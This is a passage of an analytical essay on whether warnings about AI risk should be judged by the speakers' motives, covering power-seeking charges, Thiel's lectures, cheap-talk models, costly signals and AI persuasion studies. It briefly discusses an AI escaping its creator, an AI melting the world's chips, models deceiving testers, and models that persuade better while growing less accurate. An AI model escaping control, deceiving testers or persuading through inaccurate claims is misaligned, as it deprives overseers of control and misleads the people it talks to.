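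Ngo then argued that the world defends itself against anyone who seems to be accumulating power. Outsiders can't see motives, and selfish people give noble reasons too, so outsiders look at who would end up with more power and resist them. His examples of these defences included complaints about billionaire donors, the question of whose values AI will follow, and the movement to speed up AI and keep it open to everyone. He expected that as AI became more important, the struggles over it would attract people who are extremely good at winning them. Safety advocates who had staked everything on gaining power would then probably lose.

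He therefore advised them to inform the public, support mechanisms that keep power from concentrating, and care more about whether officials were competent than whether they already feared AI. Above all, he wanted them to stop thinking it was their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because people who believe that will try to control everyone who might spoil their plan.

Safety advocates answered Ngo in several ways. Some readers complained that his original post didn't mention that he worked for OpenAI, and he then added a disclosure. One compared him to a tobacco company employee who gives useful advice to anti-smoking campaigners but should at least say where he works. Another said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from getting far more power than any company had ever had. Ngo replied that everyone already knew companies seek power.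 That may be so, but a reader of his post could easily forget how much more power AI companies have than safety advocates.

Others doubted the comparison with other movements. One reader asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power than people who warn about AI, since some environmentalists want to reorganise society entirely. Ngo had said "most" advocacy groups and thought it unfair to demand certainty, but he had only given reasons to expect a difference, without measuring it. Comparing the groups' budgets, lobbyists and former members in government would be a first step towards measuring it.

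Several people also objected that people don't gain power by asking someone else to act. A campaigner who persuades Congress to restrict AI makes the government more powerful but gains very little herself. This reply is the best one for people with no prospect of running the new system. Ngo answered that most proposals for AI safety rules would let safety experts decide which models could be released. Whether a given proposal does so depends on who appoints those experts and who can overrule them, which a reader can check in the text of a bill.

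In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine disputed the idea that safety advocates had created their own enemies. He argued that seeking influence had only "activated and organized opposition that was always latently there", since companies have always disliked rules that cost them money. As an example of how little the opponents cared about the reasons they gave, he cited their use of money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, to accuse the New York legislator Alex Bores of being too close to Palantir.

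Ngo thought that a movement forms much more easily when it has an enemy. He said he had talked to principled libertarians who joined the opposition because of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and had seen flags daring the authorities to come and take people's computer chips. He and Levine could both be partly right. Investors would have fought costly rules even if safety advocates had behaved more humbly, but some libertarians might then have stayed out of it. It would help to know whether, among bills equally expensive for companies, those that gave officials less discretion met less resistance. California's milder 2025 law met less resistance, but it was also cheaper to obey, so it fits both explanations.

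A later reader thought Ngo's advice had become nearly irrelevant, and reasoned that American politics turns any prominent issue into a fight between the parties. Safety advocates need attention to get laws passed, so they would end up in such a fight however cooperative they were.

### Thiel on the Antichrist and world government

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir, thinks people who warn of catastrophe could bring about something worse. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025 and has since published a version in the religious magazine First Things. He uses biblical language, but most of his argument doesn't depend on it.

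Thiel observes that people's usual answer to a danger that threatens everybody is a world government. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes him applying this to existential risks generally. Frightened people will give up freedoms they would otherwise defend, so an ambitious leader can gain power by promising them safety. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) quotes Thiel's summary of how: "You talk about existential risk nonstop." Thiel identifies this leader with the Antichrist, who would stop science to keep the world safe. According to Reason (2025), he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

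The claim that crises enlarge governments has a respectable secular version. Reason compares Thiel's view with that of the historian and economist Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* that the American state grew through successive emergencies. But a larger national government is still far from a world government. Alexander's 2015 essay opens with H. G. Wells's 1914 prediction that atomic bombs would be so terrible that humanity would have to unite under a world government. After atomic bombs arrived, people talked about Armageddon for decades, but countries negotiated treaties and remained separate.

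A treaty to stop advanced AI would still require somebody to inspect data centres, and perhaps to punish a country that refused. Thiel is right that some people who fear AI have been casual about such considerable power. For years, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed building a safe AI just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Their usual example was an AI that melts all the advanced chips in the world, which they meant as an illustration of how drastic the action would have to be, not as a plan. One reader of Ngo's post remarked that a private group that tried this would have to start with terrorism and might have to move on to insurrection. Others answered that the institute was designing something for another body to run. That answer defends the institute's motives but leaves open who could restrain whoever ran it.

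Thiel's conclusion depends on whether halting advanced AI would raise the risk of tyranny more than it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose a halt would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that a permanent world tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The halt is then worth having if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by 2 percentage points, but not if it raises it by 6. An honest opponent could hold either view, but Thiel doesn't estimate either change in risk in these sources. He also concentrates on tyranny that comes from stopping AI. A government or company with far better AI than anybody else could become a tyrant too, and that danger grows if nobody stops AI.

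Fortune (2026) answers that Peter Thiel's Antichrist, who talks about ethics and global coordination, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His interests are a reason to check his argument carefully. He was one of OpenAI's original backers, and Fortune's earlier article notes that federal contracts have spread Palantir's software across American government agencies, which worries people who fear its use against political targets. But Thiel could still be right about world government, even if he has something to lose from it. His list of legionnaires is a worse fault. He groups a campaigner against fossil fuels with two writers on AI whose proposals differ, and holds all three responsible for a tyrant none of them has supported.

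### Who has the power in 2026

The companies building AI have grown far beyond what either side had in mind in 2017. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Ngo cites estimates that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on buildings and equipment than the world invests in oil and gas production. In April 2026, Anthropic, a private company, also decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

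The charge that people who warn about AI are gathering power is therefore largely correct about the heads of these companies. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all warned of catastrophe, and they control the systems they warn about. Some of them propose to give up part of that control, but they keep all of it until the proposals take effect. Amodei, for instance, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

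Funders are more mixed. Open Philanthropy bought influence at OpenAI with money meant to reduce the danger from AI, and Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind it, has invested in Anthropic. Situational Awareness, an investment fund whose founder had warned about superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, recently put $400 million into relieving a chip production shortage, according to Ngo, which should speed up AI progress. Other donors pay for research or campaigns against the labs. It is reasonable to ask whether each funder's money makes the companies stronger, and whether the funder profits if they succeed.

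The safety side's money in electoral politics is modest compared with the companies' resources, but some of it is hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that at least $5.5 million reached pro-safety political committees from donors who kept their names secret. Anthropic gave $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry committee on the other side, still had $31 million in July 2026. Leicht has warned safety donors that money which flows too narrowly and visibly "galvanises opponents, raises suspicion, and invites pushback". This is close to Ngo's point about the world's defences, and naming the donors would be an easy way to act on it.

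The charge is weakest against campaigners. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to oppose the AI race, Transformer reports, and they are very unlikely to have been trying to make Anthropic stronger. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that in Britain the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign for binding rules on superintelligence. The group has real influence, but it works by persuading elected politicians, who remain free to refuse. Ngo exempts this part of the movement from much of his criticism because it has been willing to confront the labs. He still thinks its members don't reliably distinguish plans that would give somebody a dictator's power from plans that wouldn't. They could meet this objection by saying who would enforce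 a halt, who could end it, and what would prevent the enforcers from building the forbidden AI themselves.

For researchers, the answer depends largely on what they work on and for whom. Someone at a lab who makes models easier to control may also make them more useful and so help the company grow. A researcher who leads such work at Anthropic defended it to Ngo as part of a plan that requires, among other things, that no generation of AI takes over. Ngo objected that nobody can reliably tell how close a system is to taking over, so the plan will seem to be working until it fails. They disagree about what tests can reveal, and examining either man's ambitions won't settle that. Most researchers outside the labs have little opportunity to gain power. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one of them told the member of the Prague group that he could probably earn ten times as much by helping to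 make AI more capable, but that he would rather not die.

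## When it is rational to ignore an argument and judge the speaker

When researchers disagree about what a test of an AI system would reveal, most outsiders can't tell who is right and may find it easier to judge the researchers than the test. Ben Hoffman's defence of O'Neil showed that he thought judging the researchers was often reasonable.

He believed that the vast majority of people live among "actors", who argue mainly to build coalitions, rather than "scribes", who mean what they say. He suggested that for them, taking arguments at face value is a "security vulnerability", and that it is safer to ignore the argument and look for signs, preferably ones that are hard to fake, that the speaker is a friend or an enemy.

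Suppose four in five of the arguments a woman hears are attempts to use her, and the rest are good. She loses 1 unit when she acts on an attempt to use her and gains 3 when she acts on a good argument. If she acts on every argument, she loses an average of 0.2 units per argument. If three in five of her friends' arguments are good and she acts only on what her friends tell her, she gains an average of 1.4 units each time she acts.

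Her policy works because friends are less likely to exploit her, but it doesn't help her judge whether they know what they are talking about. Their knowledge may not matter much when she is deciding which campaign to join, but it matters a great deal when she wants to know whether a model will deceive its testers, because a loyal friend may know no more about that than she does.

Hoffman called this kind of distrust "almost a fully general defense against discourse", because it keeps out true arguments along with false ones. But he didn't think sneering at people who don't understand how arguments work would cure it, since they had put up their defences for good reasons. He thought most people in scribes' jobs were really standard-bearers for one side or another.

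### Being convinced by everything

Scott Alexander had described a related defence in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", an essay on his earlier blog. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and found him convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, which were also convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who argued almost as well as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another, so they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that in a subject he didn't know, a false argument would convince him as easily as a true one, so being convinced was no evidence that an argument was true. He decided to ignore such arguments and keep the view he already held.

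Alexander justifies ignoring an argument by the listener's ignorance, whereas Hoffman justifies it by the speaker's purpose. An honest, well-meaning crank would pass Hoffman's test and still mislead you.

Learned helplessness also doesn't support the opposite conclusion. A reader in 2017 who couldn't assess the arguments for a singularity could reasonably have kept her earlier view, but not become more confident that no singularity would come. One person who discussed Hoffman's post said that O'Neil seemed to be confidently stating that her own group was correct, rather than admitting that she couldn't evaluate the arguments.

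The rule also has a drawback when the world is changing quickly. In 2017 it would have protected people from a lot of nonsense about AI, but it would also have led them to dismiss anyone who said AI agents would be breaking into companies within ten years.

### How much a biased speaker can tell you

A listener can believe a speaker in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much someone can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants something slightly different. It is the standard account of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't check. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the answers are useless. The model covers cases between this one and the one where both sides want exactly the same thing and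 can simply talk.

Let the danger from a new AI system be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows θ, but a lawmaker doesn't. The lawmaker chooses a, the strictness of a rule, and wants it to match the danger, so her loss is (a − θ)². The expert wants the rule to be stricter by an amount b, which both of them know, so his loss is (a − θ − b)².

The expert can't credibly report the exact number. If b is 0.1 and the lawmaker believes whatever he says, he will say 0.5 when the truth is 0.4. She will expect this and discount his figure, which gives him a reason to exaggerate more. But he can honestly use a few vague words, such as "low" and "high", if each covers a range of values. The lawmaker then sets the rule at the middle of the range for the word he uses.

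The words keep their meaning only if an expert whose θ lies on the boundary between two ranges doesn't care which word he uses. Call the boundary t, the width of the range below it w, and the width of the range above it v. The lawmaker will choose either t − w/2 or t + v/2. The expert wants t + b, so he doesn't care which she chooses only if t + b is halfway between them, at t + (v − w)/4. So v = w + 4b, and each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Wolitzky (2024) derives the same condition in *Lecture 4*.

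If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits how large N can be.

| Bias b | Most messages that can differ in meaning | Boundaries | Lawmaker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so she learns nothing | None | 0.083 |

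With a bias of 0.1, the expert can say only "low" or "high", yet this removes more than 60% of the loss the lawmaker would suffer if she ignored him. She would therefore lose a lot by refusing to listen to anyone with an interest in the answer. "Low" is the more useful word, because it tells her that θ is below 0.3, while "high" leaves everything from 0.3 to 1. A person who leans towards alarm is thus more informative when he says there is little to worry about. The reverse is true of an investor who wants looser rules, who is more informative on the rare occasions when he expresses alarm.

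Whatever the expert's bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the lawmaker ignores him. The expert then has no reason to choose his words carefully, so they tell her nothing and she is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling. Two communities with equally biased speakers could therefore end up with different habits, one listening and one not, much like Hoffman's scribes and actors. Wolitzky points out that in this version of the model both sides prefer the equilibrium that conveys more information, so people may go on distrusting one another even though they would all gain by stopping. If the bias b is 0.25 or more, however, they have nothing to gain, because babbling is the only equilibrium.

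### Rivals, reputations and checkable claims

Arguments about AI rarely fit the model, in which one speaker talks once, about one number, to a listener who knows exactly how biased the speaker is.

A second speaker can help the listener a lot. In Wolitzky's lecture, the listener has an action that both speakers dislike, and takes it whenever their reports disagree. Neither can then gain by lying alone, so both tell the truth. A lawmaker could try this by threatening a safety advocate and an investor with a bill they both hate, but such bills are hard to find. The method also fails if the speakers agree on a lie beforehand, which is a reason not to treat the heads of several AI companies as independent witnesses when they want the same law.

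A speaker with an enormous bias can also be credible about a comparison. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants the customer to buy something. The customer learns nothing if he praises both. But he doesn't care which one she buys, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and in the example telling her raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A campaigner who wants people to be as frightened as possible may likewise be a good source on whether AI-designed pathogens are a bigger danger than AI hacking, provided either answer would suit him equally well.

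The listener usually has to guess at the speaker's bias, and *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows how this can stop honest people from saying what they think. In its model, the listener can't tell whether an adviser shares his aims or always pushes for the same decision. The adviser gives advice twice, and the listener finds out after the first decision what the right one was. Recommending the decision a biased adviser would push for damages the adviser's reputation even if the recommendation turns out to be correct, because biased advisers make it more often. An honest adviser who wants to be heard next time therefore has a reason to lie now, and if she cares enough about the future, her first piece of advice conveys no information.

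Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. The same problem could face a researcher who has found something alarming in a model and doesn't want colleagues to take her for a "doomer", or one in AI ethics who privately thinks extinction is possible. Judging speakers by what their conclusions suggest about them changes what they say. Morris doesn't rule this out, because biased advisers are also restrained by the threat to their reputation, and listeners learn whom to trust. Which effect is largest depends on the case.

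Finally, people can check many claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, models in which speakers can keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone could verify what they said. In those models, silence reveals information. If every AI company has to run the same safety test and may publish the result, the company with the best score will publish it. People will then suspect the others of doing worse, so the second-best company will publish too, and so on down to the worst. This works only if the public knows that the test took place, which is a good argument for requiring it.

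### Paying to be believed

Hoffman's solution was for trustworthy people to send costly signals, acts too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said. Imagine two employees of an AI company who both warn about its products. The first wants a career in public speaking and would gain $200,000 from being believed. The second thinks the warning might save her children's lives and would pay $3 million to be believed. If they could prove their sincerity by giving up $1 million, only the second would do it.

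The money needn't go to anyone useful. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studies a version of Sobel and Crawford's model in which the speaker can publicly destroy money. Doing so can make messages credible that would not be credible as talk alone. But paying only shows that someone means what they say, and they may still be wrong. It is weaker evidence of sincerity if the person is too rich to miss the money, or if the sacrifice brings fame. Hoffman asked for signals through "channels that have not yet been compromised", and resigning from an AI company may already be partly compromised, since people now become well known for it.

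Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is among the better examples. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him the equity he had already earned, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' equity, but this doesn't weaken the signal, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. It is hard to see why he would do this unless he was seriously worried about the company, or at least cared a great deal about being free to speak.

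It is much weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's forecasts. He went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which people survive after a slowdown. In October 2025 Jessica Taylor said she found it very hard to take seriously and that parts of it seemed calculated, because a short delay made such a convenient difference to the ending. In the same conversation, Zack Davis, a blogger in Hoffman's circle who published the exchange, said Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast to 2029.

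The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, was much less risky to sign. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company that disliked the letter could hardly have dismissed them all, and asking for tools is less provocative than asking one's employer to stop. Within two months, several of the companies' leaders were calling for a slower pace. Signing may still have gone against the employees' financial interests, since many people at such companies hold shares in them. The letter is best seen as testimony from many people who know the work. Their number makes it unlikely that the view is one person's eccentric opinion, but people who work in the same few offices can share the same mistake.

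In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

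The three certainly suffered, but their loss counts as a signal only if they expected it and went ahead anyway. If Korbak thought he was simply doing his job, his messages to METR don't show that he was willing to lose it. Disputing the dismissal doesn't show much either, because people want to clear their names whether or not they broke a rule. OpenAI's statement is also weak evidence, since a company that had punished criticism would say the same thing as one that hadn't. The messages and the policy would be far better evidence than anybody's tone or reputation, and an independent person could read them without publishing the secrets.

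The dismissals may have changed how to interpret other employees' behaviour, whoever is right. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, employees who now criticise OpenAI are taking a bigger risk and deserve more credence, and silence from the rest is less reassuring than before.

### Machines that can argue for anything

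Hoffman took the idea of arguments as a security problem from an exchange earlier in 2017 between Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They were commenting on Taylor's post *Autopoietic systems and difficulty of AGI alignment*. Wei Dai expected that people would one day be able to give a machine any conclusion and a target audience, and get back the most convincing arguments for it. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk having their values "hijacked". Christiano thought people might live to see a time when it was considered risky for a browser to show a stranger's sentences without checking them. Hoffman asked whether most people already lived in that world.

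Machines can now do much of what Wei Dai described. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the time.

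Giving the models information about the person they were talking to made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, a smaller effect than Wei Dai expected. More worryingly, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

When he wrote, people were still better than machines at some kinds of persuasion, but they have since lost much of that advantage. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinion by an average of 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The comparison favoured the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

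*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported a harder test, comparing AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. AI also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

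The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, so its main strength seems to have been the amount of information it could give people.

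The forecast has partly come true. For written arguments, anyone can now get a better advocate than a champion debater, on either side of a political question. But these experiments measured opinions about policies, which are easier to change than values, and participants were given only one side. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. People still read strangers' arguments without taking precautions, and most come to no harm.

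The results undermine the useful shortcut of trusting speakers who know many details when you can't check their argument. Someone who could produce 25 relevant facts in a conversation had probably put effort into studying the subject. But in the 2025 experiments, one model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Such detail now takes almost no effort to produce and may even accompany inaccuracy. A listener would do better to look up two or three of the claims, and perhaps to insist on hearing them one at a time.

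Judging the speaker has also become harder. Wei Dai asked how a browser could determine whom to trust if somebody could corrupt your friends or take over their accounts. He rejected cutting off all contact because he didn't think he could work out his own values without talking to other people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A machine that can produce arguments on demand can presumably also produce the phrases that members of a group use to recognise one another. Signs of friendship that are hard to fake, such as years of acquaintance, will matter more, but strangers have few of them.

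### Bricks, robots and religions

People also judge a belief by the kind of story it resembles. This was the main subject of the October 2025 conversation that Davis published, along with emails from that August. He, Taylor and Michael Vassar, who had once run Yudkowsky's institute, were talking to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the ideas behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Metz had compared belief in a singularity to religion.

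The comparison to religion has some merit. Davis himself had written at 17 that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. In the conversation he agreed that a group debating what its canonical text means was like a religion, and Taylor agreed that Yudkowsky's writings contained mystical elements. Metz complained, fairly, that people in the community made the comparison all the time and were upset only when he reported it.

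Davis objected to what people infer from the comparison. He wrote to Metz that those who worry about AI put it in the same "literary genre" as global warming or asteroid strikes, and added that sorting beliefs by genre was a mistake. An asteroid heading for Earth is no less likely to hit because the warning sounds like the Book of Revelation. Resemblance can still justify some initial doubt, since people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. But a critic can choose the most embarrassing comparison, because any new danger resembles several things.

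Vassar made the same mistake in the other direction when he cited the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Frankenstein and the Czech play that gave us the word "robot" to argue that the danger was obvious to ordinary people. A fear's resemblance to religion or fiction doesn't show whether it is true. Taylor used fiction more carefully, to explain a claim that people can test without it. She brought up the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI escapes from its creator, to explain that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to escape, because it could pursue the goal better outside.

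Metz compared the danger to a brick that might fall on his head as he left the house, and asked how likely AI was to kill him that day. Taylor tried to estimate this by supposing that a superintelligence will arrive at a random moment in the next hundred years. The chance of its arriving today is then about 1 in 36,500, which must be multiplied by the chance that it kills people. If that chance is even, the result is about 1 in 73,000, roughly forty times an American's daily risk of dying on the road. But this figure depends on treating every day in the century as equally likely. Metz was right to press her on "today", since a superintelligence that nobody had heard of was surely less likely to arrive that day than on a typical day in 2060.

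His other objection was that bricks exist, whereas the AI in question may not. Davis answered that the brick falling just as Metz walks out is hypothetical too. That is correct, but people can count past deaths from falling bricks and can't do the same for superintelligence, so an estimate about AI deserves wider margins of error. But it isn't in a separate category where, as Metz had put it on a 2021 podcast, "we can make any claim we want". A forecaster who says 70% should be right about seven times in ten, and anyone can check. Davis added that this applies to sceptics too. Someone who says that progress may stop because trends sometimes do is also making an argument about probabilities.

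Judging people by their past forecasts also carries risks for those who give warnings. Davis worried that if the current kind of AI turned out not to be the superintelligence Yudkowsky feared, people would justifiably stop trusting the movement for crying wolf, even though the real danger might come five or fifteen years later. A failed forecast is a good reason to trust the forecaster less, but not to stop watching for the danger.

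The conversation was also full of the habits that Hoffman had described. Some of Davis's supporters had criticised him for talking to Metz because they blamed Metz for exposing Alexander's identity, so they were judging the speaker by whether he was a friend. Vassar wanted a chatbot to act as a neutral referee, but he dictated the introduction and told it that he hoped it would call out "total nonsense" and "stonewalling". The chatbot was not neutral because it had heard only one party's description of the quarrel, and Metz had reason to be unimpressed.

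Davis called the community a "doomsday cult" and almost immediately added that doomsday was still real. Metz repeated the phrase and asked why the community had become one. Vassar protested, but Davis conceded that Metz was using his words. Davis's two statements are compatible, because a group can behave like a cult and still be right about a danger. He feared that readers would think calling the community a cult settled whether doomsday was real.

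Metz told Davis that the book would be different from the newspaper articles. He could have said this whether or not it was true, as Davis half recognised when he wondered aloud why he was acting as if he believed it. Davis decided to keep talking anyway, out of what he called faith that somebody might use an honest description of the world. He was taking a risk, but readers will be able to compare the book with the transcript.

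## How much a charge about motives should change a belief

Like the future readers of Metz's book, people who hear a warning about AI can usually check something for themselves. They may be unable to test a model, but they can read what an outside tester found or find out whether a company was hacked. After that, they need to know how much the speaker's motives should still count.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

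In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the critic and Christian writer, gave the name "Bulverism" to explaining an opponent's belief instead of answering it. In his essay of that title, he invents a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man. Ezekiel, aged five, concludes that he will never need to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and then explain why they believe what they do.

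Lewis answered with the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying the man's psychology won't reveal his balance. The man's wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

Ezekiel's method is the genetic fallacy, which one of Torres's critics complained about. A personal attack made instead of a reply is an ad hominem argument. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* gives an old American example. When the Democrats claimed that a protective tariff would raise the cost of living, an opponent answered by bringing up one of the Democrats' past failings. That does not show they were wrong about tariffs. But according to the textbook, character is relevant when weighing a witness's testimony.

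Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Argument Screens Off Authority" explains why testimony and argument differ in this way. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But experts are worth believing because they tend to believe what there are good arguments for, and good arguments tend to support what is true. Someone who has the whole argument and can follow it has no further use for the expert's opinion:

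P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)

The speaker's motives then stop mattering too, since they only affect how far the speaker can be trusted. But Yudkowsky conceded that listeners can rarely ignore authority entirely. Suppose a company publishes one alarming test result, and a reader confirms that the test was sound and the arithmetic correct. The reader still doesn't know whether the company ran twenty tests and published only the most alarming result. She has to trust the company about that, so its motives still matter.

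Critics often attack a speaker's authority when the speaker hasn't claimed any. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of research on bad arguments, describes abuse that looks reasonable because it resembles a legitimate challenge to an expert. If a researcher publishes her test results and a critic replies that nobody should trust someone paid by an AI company, he is rejecting an appeal to her own authority that she never made.

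In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White asks what people should do when they learn something embarrassing about the origin of their beliefs. One of his cases is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who accepted a distinction his teachers at Oxford took for granted, and later realised that he would probably have learned to reject it at Harvard. White doubts that such a history undermines a belief by itself. If Cohen had a reason for doubt, it was mainly that able philosophers elsewhere had considered the same arguments and disagreed, which he could have known without thinking about his own education.

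A researcher who fears extinction because a college friend once lent her a book is in Cohen's position, and so is one who dismisses the risk because his supervisor did. The first researcher has more reason to doubt her belief if she learns that her friends hid every good objection from her, because they could then have convinced her whether or not the danger was real. She should go back to whatever she would have thought without their influence. That doesn't mean concluding that the danger isn't real, though people who expose someone's motives often overlook this.

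### Putting numbers on a suspicious warning

If 300 of 1,000 new AI models are dangerous, a listener who has heard nothing about a particular model should think there is a 30% chance it is dangerous.

A disinterested source warns about 270 of the 300 dangerous models (90%) and, by mistake, 210 of the 700 safe ones (30%). A model it warns about therefore has a probability of 270/480, or 0.56, of being dangerous. An interested source, which gains from alarm, also warns about 270 of the dangerous models, but it warns about 560 of the safe ones (80%), so the probability is only 270/830, or 0.33.

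Now somebody independent tests the model. The test is positive for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a positive result is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Disinterested source warned | Interested source warned | Nobody has said anything |
|---|---|---|---|
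| Before the test | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| After a positive test | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After a negative test | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The interested source's warning is very weak evidence, but it still raises the probability slightly, from 0.3 to 0.33, so a listener who exposes the motive should go back to roughly what she thought before and no lower. A positive test result changes her belief much more. It takes a listener who had heard only the interested source from 0.33 to 0.81, and halves the gap between her and someone who had heard the disinterested one.

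A listener is often unsure whether the charge about motives is true. If she thinks the source is equally likely to be interested or disinterested, the warning should bring her probability to 0.41. Ten warnings from interested sources about the same model would bring it to 0.58, slightly higher than one disinterested warning would, but only if each source decided independently whether to warn.

A listener learns more from an interested source when it doesn't warn, much as in the cheap-talk model described earlier. If the source says nothing about an AI model, the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.18.

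A motive counts against the truth of a warning only if it makes the speaker more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true. Suppose a company exaggerates the danger of its safe models but often keeps quiet about dangerous ones for fear of lawsuits. If it warns about 90% of its safe models and 50% of its dangerous ones, a warning should lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.19. This accusation is much more specific than saying that the company profits from fear, and it needs its own evidence, such as dangers that the company hid in the past.

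The test also has to be independent. If the company runs it and would announce a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 instead of 9. The listener whose probability was 0.33 then raises it only to 0.42. A critic who suspects a company's motives therefore has good reason to demand outside testing and to take the results into account.

### How people respond to attacks on the speaker

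*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on how much personal attacks sway people, one with 439 college students and one with 199 adults. Participants read a series of scientific claims, each followed by an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both, and said what they thought of the claim. Attacks on the scientist seemed to do about as much damage as attacks on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest about as much as alleged fraud.

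The first result is less irrational than it looks. People who cannot examine a scientist's data have to take her word for them, so an attack on her honesty is also an indirect attack on her evidence. The second result is harder to defend, because made-up data are worthless, while a scientist with a conflict of interest may have reported her data accurately. Anyone can accuse nearly everybody who works on AI of a conflict of interest, so it is worrying if that accusation is as damaging as one of fraud.

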